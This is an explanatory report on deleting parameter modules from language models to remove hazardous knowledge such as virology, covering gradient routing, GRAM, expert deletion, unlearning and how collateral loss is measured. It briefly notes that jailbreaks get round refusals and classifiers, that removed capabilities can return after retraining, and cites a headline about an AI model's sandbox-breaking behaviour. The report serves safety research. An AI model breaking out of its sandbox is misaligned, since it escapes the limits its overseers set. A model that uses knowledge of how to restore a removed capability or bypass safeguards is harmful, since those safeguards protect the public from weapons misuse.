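# Removing a capability by deleting a module: what the model loses and what it keeps

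## What deleting a module means and what it is meant to achieve

Large language models learn from many kinds of text and normally store what they learn in one shared set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Usually nobody can identify and remove the parameters that hold knowledge of virology, because the same parameters are also used for other subjects. Some researchers have tried to change this by building a model, or altering a finished one, so that knowledge of one domain collects in a module, a set of parameters that a developer can switch off or delete as a unit. Running the model without the module is called ablation, or simply deletion.

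In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code, scientific papers and a small amount of material from virology and three other specialist fields. Virology had its own module of about 49 million parameters, spread across the model's layers. With that module on, the model predicts virology papers about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the same text. A developer who wants only a vetted biosecurity laboratory to have the virology capability could delete the module from the version everyone else uses. The developer would then need to check whether the rest of the model still works and whether the virology capability is gone.

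Here, virology is the target domain, and the texts about it are the forget data. The core is general ability, and the retained domains are the other specialist fields in which the model should keep its ability. The full model is the weights with the module in place, and the excised model is the same weights without it.

### How a module fits into a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

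loss = −log p(next token)

If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is 4.6. Researchers average the loss over text the model did not see in training, so a low average on virology papers means the model predicts virology papers well. Training software computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little (the gradient), then shifts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

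Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers through which each token travels as a vector, a long list of numbers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, through a large number of small units, the neurons, each of which reacts to some pattern in the vector and adds its own contribution. Because these contributions add up, a developer can sort the neurons into groups and leave one group out of the sum. Roland and colleagues write a layer with *n* groups in this way:

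output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

Here h is the input vector, each E is a group of neurons, and each m is 1 or 0. The first group is the core and always has m = 1. The other groups are the modules, and deleting the virology module means setting its m to 0 in every layer.

The formula guarantees only that the module's own contribution disappears. Later layers may rely on that contribution for something unrelated to viruses, and the core may have learned some virology too.

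A mixture-of-experts layer also contains parallel MLP blocks, called experts, but a small trained component called the router picks a few of them for each token. If an expert is deleted, the tokens it would have received go to other experts, which may or may not process them well. The modules of Roland and colleagues have no router. Instead, whoever runs the model decides which modules are on.

Adapters are small modules that a developer adds to a model after its main training. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that together have few parameters. Removing the correction restores W exactly, so deleting the adapter cannot damage the base model. However, the base model may have been poor to begin with, or may already have contained some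 virology knowledge.

A developer can delete a module by multiplying its output by zero whenever the model runs (at inference) or by removing its parameters from the file. The model writes the same text either way, but the first method is easier to reverse. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's multiplier from zero to one, the capability returned to its ordinary level while core performance stayed steady. This is convenient on a company's own servers, because one copy of the model can serve the laboratory with virology on and the public with virology off. It offers no protection once someone downloads the model or steals the weights from the server, because anyone with the file can change the zero back to a one. For open-weight releases, where the developer publishes the file, Roland and colleagues therefore suggest removing the dangerous modules before distribution.

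### Why anyone wants this

Virology is dual-use knowledge because much of what a vaccine maker needs to know would also help someone make a weapon. The surest way to keep this knowledge from users is to give them a model that never learned it. In data filtering, the developer removes the target data from the training text and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers usually judge other removal methods against data filtering.

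Filtering requires a separate training run for each capability profile, which is Roland and colleagues' term for the set of capabilities that a given deployment gets. Their main comparison had five profiles, so filtering took five times the compute of a single model. Just four domains that can each be on or off make sixteen profiles. One model with four modules can cover all sixteen, at least in principle.

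In practice, developers train one model, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block the bad ones. Roland and colleagues point out in a shorter account of their work that these measures control behaviour but leave the underlying knowledge in the model. Users can get round these safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks, and developers must retune them for every release.

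Anthropic's releases are a current example. Its *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company's safeguards redirect several kinds of dual-use request to its Opus models, which are less capable. So a biologist without clearance who makes such a request gets an answer from a weaker model, even though the one she is paying for may well be able to give a better one.

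Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will still block some harmless requests. It kept the same arrangement in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with the new Fable than with the old one in early testing, though the classifiers still block most biology research tasks.

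Deleting a module would remove the capability instead of guarding access to it, but it would probably be less selective than a classifier. Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in software but may not write the code that exploits them, and a classifier can draw that line because it examines each request. A cybersecurity module would probably hold both skills, so deleting it would remove both. Roland and colleagues state that nobody has applied the method to Anthropic's production models, although two of the researchers who worked with Roland are at Anthropic and the company supplied computing power for the larger experiments.

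Post-hoc unlearning takes less compute than filtering. It changes the weights of a finished model so that the model no longer shows a capability. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe one method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They prompt a model to act as a novice at, say, bioterrorism, then as an expert, and record the difference between its internal activations. They then train the model further to push its activations on hazardous text in the novice's direction, while a second term in the loss penalizes changes to its activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues proposed serving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users such as virology researchers. Modules are supposed to make the same division possible within one model.

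Unlearning of this kind changes the model's parameters somewhat but removes none of them, so the knowledge may still be there but out of reach. The speaker in *Gradient Routing*, a short talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, also warns that if training penalises correct predictions on certain data, the model may keep the capability and just not show it on that data. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, the kind that Roland and colleagues built, avoid this penalty by letting the model learn the subject and controlling where in the model that learning happens.

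### Two benchmarks

Li and colleagues also supplied the test that many removal experiments use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The version they describe has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

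The public questions measure dangerous knowledge only by proxy, because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies next to it or forms a part of it. To test the proxy, they used 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy, though it comes from only two models.

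A high WMDP score does not show that a model can put together the steps for making a weapon. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the facts is unlikely to be much help with this. But a low score shows only that the model did not choose the right answers to multiple-choice questions asked in the usual way.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is used alongside WMDP to test general knowledge across many subjects, also with four options per question. Li and colleagues report that their method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. On individual MMLU subjects, college biology held up, but the model lost much of its introductory virology, which the method was not supposed to affect. A fall in performance on anything outside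 the target domain is collateral loss, and an average over many subjects can easily hide it when it affects an adjacent field, one that shares much of its knowledge with the target.

Roland and colleagues use cross-entropy loss instead of such exams. Loss is a strong predictor of what a model can do, but they acknowledge that it may not fully measure a model's capabilities.

### The argument for deletion

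The case for deleting a module rests on four premises:

1. The capability sits in the module.
2. The rest of the model works as well without it.
3. The rest of the model cannot do the task.
4. Nobody can cheaply restore the capability.

If all four premises are true, a developer can delete the module and release the model without releasing the capability, and users who never wanted the capability lose nothing. Each premise can fail independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

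Suppose the virology module has learned a lot of virology, but the core has learned the same facts from general biology papers. The first premise is then true in the sense that the module holds the knowledge, but the third is false, and deleting the module leaves those facts in the core.

A module may also contain something the rest of the model needs in order to use its virology knowledge, while the knowledge itself is stored elsewhere. Deleting the module then disables the knowledge without removing it, much as removing a radio's fuse silences the radio but leaves the loudspeaker intact. The model fails every question, as the third premise requires, but the first premise is false. The fourth may be false too, because a little retraining might repair the connection to that knowledge.

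An unlearning method can damage a model's general abilities even when it removes little of the targeted knowledge. Li and colleagues tried an earlier unlearning technique, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B. The model's WMDP biology score fell by only 6 points, to 59.5%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by more than 13 points. A developer who checked only whether the WMDP score fell would have counted this as progress.

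The word "cheaply" in the fourth premise needs a standard. Given enough text and computing power, anyone can teach virology to a model that was never trained on a virology paper, so no method can make recovery impossible. The sensible standard is whether the excised model takes about as much effort to retrain as a filtered model. A recovery test measures this by training both on the same small sample of forget data. In one such test, Roland and colleagues found that most of what MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method, had suppressed came back.

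The third premise needs the same comparison. A filtered model still knows cell biology and chemistry, and it will use them to work out or guess a fair number of virology answers. "Cannot do the task" therefore has to mean something like "does it no better than a model that never had the target data". A stricter standard would require removing some general biology, and then the second premise would no longer hold. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach has this limit, and that a clean separation may be impossible by any method where the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

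## How the loss elsewhere is measured

The case for deletion assumes that the rest of the model works as well without the module. It doesn't specify what standard "as well" refers to. Collateral loss is a difference between two models on some domain outside the target:

collateral loss = score of the reference model − score of the excised model

If the score is cross-entropy, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. Researchers have three sensible reference models, and a model with a module deleted can look undamaged compared with one of them and clearly worse compared with another.

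### Three models to compare with

Comparing the excised model with the full model isolates the effect of the deletion. This comparison matters to a user whose full model is replaced by the excised one, but it does not show whether the full model performed well.

Comparison with an ordinary model, trained on all the data with the same amount of compute, shows what the developer gave up by building a removable part in the first place. Training compute is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters active on each token, so extra modules increase the compute needed per token. Roland and colleagues shortened the training of their modular models until the totals matched. The models can still differ in size. In one of their experiments, on synthetic children's stories sorted by topic, the core's MLP blocks were about 9% narrower than the ordinary model's, so the excised model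 may have done slightly worse just because it was smaller.

A filtered model, trained without the target data, shows how much damage comes from the missing knowledge itself. A model trained without virology papers is probably a little worse at general biology, and that loss should not be attributed to the module. Other methods can still do better than filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues claim a better balance between what a model keeps and what it loses. They concede that their method is somewhat less compute-efficient, so a comparison with a filtered model should include compute.

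The total cost relative to the ordinary model has two parts:

ordinary − excised = (ordinary − full) + (full − excised)

The first bracket is the loss from preparing the model for deletion, and the second is the loss from the deletion itself. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) report enough in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* to calculate both. They added new experts to finished mixture-of-experts models, trained the hazardous knowledge into those experts and then deleted them. The original model, before the experts were added, takes the place of the ordinary one. The benchmarks below include ARC-C, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, which consists of maths word problems for which the model writes out its working.

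| Model and deleted domain | Benchmark | Original | Full | Excised | Preparation cost | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | MMLU | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | ARC-C | 74.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | MMLU | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | GSM8K | 71.4 | 63.1 | 53.6 | 8.3 | 9.5 |

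Deleting the experts did not lower Intern-S2's ARC-C score, but only because the model had already lost 3.6 points while Jin and colleagues were preparing it. In their abstract, they report that Qwen3.5's MMLU score changed by less than 3 points, which counts only the loss from deletion. Measured from the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. They have no filtered model to compare with, since making one would require pretraining Qwen3.5 from scratch.

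### From loss to compute

A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so Roland and colleagues convert it to a compute ratio. If a deletion raises the loss on physics papers from 2.50 to 2.60, the compute ratio is the fraction of its training run that the ordinary model had completed when its loss on those papers was 2.60.

To calculate it, they record the ordinary model's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

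L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, A sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast the loss falls, and s₀ shifts the starting point. Solving for s gives the step at which the ordinary model had a given loss:

s = (A / L)^(1/α) − s₀

They do this for the tested model's loss and for the ordinary model's final loss, then divide the first number of steps by the second. If s₀ is zero, A cancels and the formula becomes short:

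compute ratio = (L_ordinary / L_tested)^(1/α)

As an invented example, suppose α is 0.1 and the loss is 2.50 for the ordinary model and 2.60 for the tested one. The ratio is (2.50/2.60)^10, or about 0.68, so the 4% rise in loss cancels the benefit of roughly a third of the training.

The difference is so large because of the exponent 1/α. Loss falls very slowly as training goes on. With α at 0.1, halving it takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many steps, so even a small improvement late in training takes many steps. The result also depends heavily on α. With the same two losses, an α of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.82 and an α of 0.05 gives 0.46. This is why Roland and colleagues fit a separate curve for each domain and model size, and why raw differences in loss are a poor way to compare damage across domains.

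The ordinary model's final loss also goes through the fitted curve, so an error in the fit affects both the numerator and the denominator and largely cancels. Real text is never fully predictable, but the curve has no floor, so a model that beats the ordinary one can get a ratio above 1. Such ratios are less reliable because they extend the curve past the last measurement. The curve also comes from checkpoints within a single run, and Roland and colleagues lower the learning rate only near the end of that run. A ratio of 0.68 therefore means that a model is as good as the ordinary model was 68% of the way through its training, which isn't quite the same as matching a separate model trained from start to finish on 68% of the compute.

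Loss can also reflect formatting. A model that was never trained on scientific papers will predict the citations poorly as well as the virology. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the core data and processed them exactly like the specialist ones, so that differences between domains would come from the subject matter.

The compute ratio compares the model with an ordinary one, so it measures the total loss in performance. Measuring it with the module on and again with the module off separates the loss caused by deletion from the rest, and can show that deletion improved the model. In one set of runs on the children's stories, Roland and colleagues never switched a module on while training on core text. The ratio on core text was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one module on, because the active module interfered with the model's performance.

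### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice scores have a different problem, because guessing alone earns about 25%. Jin and colleagues therefore calculate how much of the accuracy above that level a method removes:

share removed = (W_before − W_after) / (W_before − 25)

W is the accuracy in percent. The formula comes from supposing that a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then 25 + 75k, so k is (W − 25)/75, and the share removed is the proportional fall in k.

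On Qwen3.5, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. This is a drop of 50.8 points out of the 58.2 above chance, so the method removed about 87% of the accuracy above chance. Dividing the new score by the old one gives 39%, which overstates how much knowledge survived because both scores include the 25% expected from guessing. On Gemma 4, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only 21 points, from 50.8% to 29.4%, but that was 83% of the accuracy above chance.

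The same correction for chance makes sense for collateral loss. The 5.2 points that Qwen3.5 lost on MMLU are about 9% of its above-chance accuracy. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so chance accuracy is close to zero, and Gemma 4's fall from 71.4% to 53.6% is a loss of 25% of its accuracy.

The formula becomes unstable when the starting score is low. If a model starts at 30%, losing one percentage point counts as losing a fifth of its score above chance. A score below 25% after the deletion gives a loss above 100%, which may mean that the model still identifies right answers and avoids them. Models also don't guess at random, and one that can rule out two of the four options will average 50% on questions it cannot answer.

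### A row for every deleted module

A study with several modules should test each deletion on every domain and put the results in one table. The compute ratios below are invented to show how such a table works. The ordinary model would have 1.00 in every column.

| Model | Virology | Cybersecurity | General biology | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Virology module deleted | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
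| Cybersecurity module deleted | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Equal number of random neurons deleted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Filtered model, no virology data | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Where the deleted module matches the column, the entry shows how well the removal worked. The other entries in the deletion rows show collateral loss. For example, after the virology deletion, the excised model is 0.14 below the ordinary one on general biology, with 0.03 of that loss from preparation and 0.11 from deletion. The filtered model is 0.10 below the ordinary one, so the excised model loses only 0.04 more than the filtered model.

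Published results cover only parts of such a table. Roland and colleagues come closest, with a chart of five capability profiles against five sets of children's stories. But at least three of the four modules are off in every profile, so the chart doesn't show the effect of deleting just one. Jin and colleagues made separate models for biosecurity and cybersecurity and report each model's WMDP score only for its own domain, so their tables don't show whether deleting the biosecurity experts makes a model worse at cybersecurity.

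### Deleting something else as a control

If a model gets worse at virology after losing its virology module, it might have got just as much worse after losing any other part of the same size. Deleting another part of that size and comparing the results would test this.

Jin and colleagues compared deleting the added experts with deleting random original ones in one of their six settings, Intern-S2 with biosecurity experts, before the final cleaning step. Deleting the eight added experts in each layer lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. When they deleted eight random original experts per layer instead, the score averaged 78.9% over five separate draws. MMLU fell from 83.2% to 82.3% in the first case and to 82.4% in the second. The WMDP drop was therefore specific to the added experts, but deleting random experts lowered MMLU by about the same amount.

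This control matches the number of experts but not how much they contribute. The router gives a weight to each expert it picks. After training, the added experts received between 65% and 76% of the total weight on biosecurity text, depending on the model. Eight experts picked at random from the 256 original ones would receive about 1% on average. The control deletion removed far less of the computation on that text, so it's not surprising that the WMDP score hardly moved.

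Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, found evidence that contribution matters. After experts were deleted from two general models to turn them into coding specialists, the models needed the experts with large contributions, even when those experts were equally active on other kinds of text. A fairer control would delete original experts with the same combined weight as the module. This is impossible on biosecurity text, because the added experts hold most of the weight. On general text they hold about 20% in Intern-S2, and a control matched to that figure would show whether one point of MMLU is a small loss for removing that much of the computation.

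The design of Roland and colleagues' modules partly solves this problem. All four are the same size and went through the same kind of training, so each can serve as a control for the others.

Even a perfect control cannot distinguish a module that stores knowledge from one that only gives access to it. Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into Qwen3.5, saw the WMDP biology score rise from 32.4% to 80.8%, and concluded that the experts store the knowledge. They may be right, but the score would also rise if the experts only gave access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the model, just as putting the fuse back in a radio brings back the sound.

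### Where the measures go wrong

Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU's questions, so a 20-point fall in each of those subjects lowers the average score by only 3 points. A median can obscure large individual losses even more. Jin and colleagues report a median change of 0.6 points across 48 comparisons of full and excised models on general benchmarks. In one of those comparisons, Gemma 4 fell 9.5 points on GSM8K, though the loss shrank to 2.2 points after further fine-tuning.

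Average loss has the same weakness at the level of single words. The invented rise from 2.50 to 2.60 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss on one token in twenty rose by 2, which makes the right token about seven times less likely. To see which tokens were affected, Roland and colleagues took one short sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and coloured every token by how much its loss exceeded the ordinary model's. With the virology module off, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on grammatical words, and the rise almost disappeared when the module was on.

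These sentences were chosen to illustrate the effect, so they can't establish how general it is. The same pattern appeared with MaxEnt, the unlearning method whose effect mostly vanishes after retraining, so it isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. Counting the affected tokens across a large sample of core text would reveal more about collateral loss.

Small differences may be noise. One of Jha's models, with half its experts deleted, solved 89.6% of 164 programming problems, against 89.0% for the original, a difference of one problem. Both models were tested on the same problems, so only the nine that just one of them solved add to the uncertainty. Jha's 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to +4.3 points, so a real loss of 3 points is still possible. With separate sets of 164 problems, the interval would be about 7 points either way. On another benchmark, with 378 problems,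 the same model was 4.5 points worse than the original, and the interval excluded zero.

Training also adds noise, because two runs with different random seeds give slightly different models. Jin and colleagues used one seed for every training stage. In one of their settings, the excised model beat the full model on GSM8K by a point, so their many differences of less than a point probably mean little. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at most sizes but only one at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and their error bars leave out the uncertainty in the ordinary model's result.

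A model can also have a good loss but write programs badly. When Jha deleted a random half of the experts from Qwen3.6, the model's loss on held-out code improved, which would have put its compute ratio above 1, but its score on the 164 problems fell by 58 points. The model predicts each token from correct preceding text when its loss is measured, but it continues from its own output when it writes a program, so errors build up. This model ended up repeating itself.

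Roland and colleagues concede that cross-entropy may not give a complete picture. This matters more for their models than for most, because the studies they cite to link loss with task performance are about intact models, and theirs have parts missing. A collapse like the one Jha found seems unlikely, since their modules are much smaller than half the network and involve no router, and the sample stories from their excised model remain coherent. But they report no task scores that would rule it out.

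Multiple-choice tests can also miss this kind of failure, because the model only has to choose among given answers. When Jin and colleagues tried to remove cybersecurity from Qwen3.5 with an unlearning method called gradient difference, the model still scored 78.6% on MMLU, less than 4 points below the original, but its score on GSM8K fell from 85.8% to zero. Tests in which the model writes its own answers can overstate the loss if they allow only one attempt. When Jha showed each model the test it had failed and let it try again, the pruned and compressed models gained more from the second attempt than the original did.

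## Modules filled while the model is pretrained

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict billions of words of text. A developer who has labelled the virology in that text can let only some parameters learn from it, so that the knowledge collects in a module from the start. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed this technique, called gradient routing, in their 2024 paper *Gradient Routing*. In their experiments, deleting the module badly damaged the rest of the model. Roland and colleagues later avoided most of that damage by changing the training rule.

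### Expand, Route, Ablate

Training software computes gradients backwards, starting at the loss and passing from each part of the network to the parts that feed it. Gradient routing multiplies the signal on each of these connections by a weight α:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every part u that uses the output of v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, nothing passes back along that connection, and a negative α trains the parameters behind it towards worse predictions. The developer can set α differently for each piece of text, or even each word. The model still uses all its parts to make a prediction, because α affects only what it learns afterwards.

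Cloud and colleagues built a removal method on this, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers before training starts.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the text, but on words typical of the target domain, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, if necessary below zero. The new neurons learn at the full rate.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

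They first tried it on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget data were all the stories that mention a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They routed a word more strongly the more common it was in those stories relative to the others. On "tree", the original neurons learned at −0.75 times the normal rate. "Bird", which is about four times as common in the forget stories as in the others, was routed less strongly, and "the" was not routed at all.

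The model without the module was also worse at the other stories, and the loss grew with the amount of text the routing applied to. In a story about a girl named Lily, it wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing word is presumably "tree", but the same story also contains an error unrelated to trees, "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same 64 extra neurons per layer but no routing, and deleting those neurons had almost no effect. So the damage to the routed model came from what routing had put into its extra neurons or kept out of the rest of the model, not simply from having fewer neurons.

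The larger test was on virology, with a model of 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA", "vaccine" and "cell", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The training text was about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages plus about half of the biology text that comes with WMDP as forget data. They measured the loss before and after deleting the 80 neurons from each of those layers:

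| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 1.687 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 1.638 |
| Ordinary web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 1.939 |

Deletion hurt ordinary web text more than virology, and made the right token there about seven times less likely on average.

Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned the excised model on web pages for 32 steps, or about 4 million tokens (0.03% of the original training), with the deleted neurons still off. After this and a short retraining on two virology samples, the loss was only 0.032 above its starting point on web text but still 0.182 above it on virology. That so little training repaired most of the damage on web text suggests that the model had kept its general knowledge, and that the loss had risen because the remaining neurons had never worked without the deleted ones.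 Most of the initial rise on virology probably had the same cause, and the part specific to virology was closer to 0.18 than to 1.69.

In this method, the special neurons run on every word of every text and learn from ordinary text like any other neurons. Nothing in training discourages the rest of the network from relying on them.

### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer follows the formula from the beginning of this report, h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in), with one large core block and several small modules. They called the modules experts in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper. During training, the label on the text determines which modules can run.

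The model trains on one batch of text at a time, and each batch comes from a single source, either core text or one of the special domains. With virology as the special domain, there are four cases:

| Batch | How often | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core text | 1 − p_cr | Core only | Core |
| Core text | p_cr | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | p_as | Core and virology module | Both |
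| Virology | 1 − p_as | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

p_cr stands for core robustness and p_as for auxiliary spread. A third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often training uses data from each special domain. A module that is off during a batch learns nothing from it.

In the 800-million-parameter model, p_as was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. The core also includes everything the modules share, such as the attention blocks and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Whatever those parts learn about viruses stays in the model after deletion.

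GRAM labels whole batches, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate labels single words, and GRAM never trains the core in reverse. More importantly, GRAM turns the modules off for most core text. It also gives the core and each module a separate optimiser, the component that turns gradients into parameter changes. This is probably necessary because common optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, so a parameter can change even on a step where its gradient is zero.

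The form of the module seems to matter little. In a test on a 100-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues replaced the small MLP modules with low-rank adapters, kept the training rule, and got much the same scores.

### Why the core comes to depend on a module

Roland and colleagues varied both probabilities on a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics as the special domains. The scores below are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary model trained on all the data.

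With p_cr at 0, the core scores 0.98 when every module is off and 0.87 when one is on. The module has never learned to produce useful output on core text, and the core has never learned to handle that output.

With p_cr at 1, some module is on for every core batch, so the core never processes core text without a module. Deleting all the modules then leaves a core score of only 0.79. If a module is always present while the model learns ordinary text, the rest of the network adjusts to it, whatever knowledge the module was meant to hold. This adjustment is the main way deletion causes collateral loss in GRAM. The virology neurons in Expand, Route, Ablate were also always present, which is probably a large part of why deleting them did so much harm.

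When p_cr is between about 0.4 and 0.8, the core scores about 0.93 whether a module is on or off. But raising p_cr from 0 to 1 lowers the score on retained topics from 1.05 to 0.92, because the modules use part of their capacity for core text. The score on forgotten topics falls less, from 0.77 to 0.71.

The best setting therefore depends on what the developer plans to release. If every copy will have all its modules deleted, p_cr should be at or near 0, where the excised core is strongest. If one model has to serve several capability profiles, the core must work with modules on or off, and in these runs that requirement made the excised model about 0.05 worse.

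The other probability, p_as, controls how much the core learns from the special topics. The middle row is the setting that Roland and colleagues chose for their main test, and p_cr is 0.5 throughout:

| p_as | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

A story about aliens also teaches general skills, such as writing English, characters, dialogue and endings. Letting the core learn from such stories makes the core better at all stories, but the core then keeps more of the topic after deletion. Every score in the table rises together, so no value of p_as gives both the best core and the lowest score on forgotten topics. Roland and colleagues recommend a p_as between 0.3 and 0.5 and a p_cr between 0.2 and 0.5.

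### Children's stories: GRAM against filtering

The main test on stories used Simple Stories, a synthetic collection of about 2 million stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues took the first four topics in alphabetical order as special domains: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 formed the core data. They trained a GRAM model of roughly 26 million parameters and tested it in five profiles, one with every module deleted and four with a single module on. For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one for each profile.

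These are the averages over all five profiles. MaxEnt is the post-hoc unlearning method mentioned earlier, and DEMix is an older modular design.

| Method | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM is 0.02 behind filtering on core text, which is within the uncertainty of three training runs.

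GRAM scores 0.77 on a forgotten topic, about the same as the filtered model, which scores 0.78 without having been trained on any stories about that topic. The filtered model gets that far on vocabulary, grammar and the usual course of a children's story, all of which it learned from the other topics. Only the range from about 0.78 to 1 measures knowledge of the topic itself. GRAM is at the bottom of that range, so its score doesn't mean that it kept three quarters of what it was supposed to lose.

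Roland and colleagues describe an ideal method as one that scores 0 on forgotten domains. No model that can write English could do that.

The sample stories show the same thing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the GRAM model has him find a small glowing alien. With the module deleted, he sees tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also writes about a robot. Both models still introduce something odd and mechanical that fits the prompt, but not an alien.

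How much a model can learn about a topic from stories about other topics depends on the topic. On stories about deadlines, the filtered model scores only 0.65 and GRAM 0.61, so deadlines must be harder than most topics to learn this way.

A forgotten-topic score below the filtered model's is evidence of better removal only if the core score is at least roughly equal to the filtered model's. With p_as at 0, the forgotten-topic score fell to 0.69, but the core score also fell to 0.90. A model that is worse at stories in general will also be worse at stories about aliens.

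DEMix takes this to the extreme. It has the lowest forgotten score by far because it is bad at everything.

### Why the core has to be shared

DEMix, by Gururangan and colleagues, predates gradient routing. It gives every domain its own expert in each layer, and all experts are the same size. Core text goes through the core expert, and a story about aliens goes only through the alien expert. All domains share the attention blocks but no MLP block.

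Roland and colleagues attribute the poor scores to a shortage of data. If topics are about equally common, the alien expert trains on only about 2% of the stories and must learn basic English from them, because it can't use what the core expert has learned. A GRAM module can be small because the core always runs beside it and already handles the English.

The table supports this explanation. DEMix scored 0.18 on retained topics, where it used the topic's own expert, and 0.26 on forgotten topics, where it used the core expert instead. Oddly, then, using a topic's own expert seems to have made the model slightly worse at stories on that topic. The retained score is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but at the least the topic experts didn't help.

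The core expert was trained on the great majority of the stories, so a shortage of data cannot explain the core score of 0.25. Roland and colleagues also mention the experts' equal size as a weakness, which may matter more here. Because the comparison changes both the sharing and the sizes, it doesn't show how much of GRAM's advantage comes from the shared core alone.

DEMix also does better when the domains are closer in size. Cloud and colleagues tested it with two experts on data that was one-fifth forget stories. When every forget story was labelled, deleting the forget expert made the model worse at those stories.

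### Four to twenty modules

A developer might want modules to control many more than four subjects, so Roland and colleagues repeated the story experiment with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 special topics. They kept special topics at 20% of the training text, so more topics meant less text for each.

Increasing the number of modules from 4 to 20 did not in itself make the core worse. The core score stayed at about 0.88 and the retained score at about 0.9. The forgotten score ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat with the number of topics.

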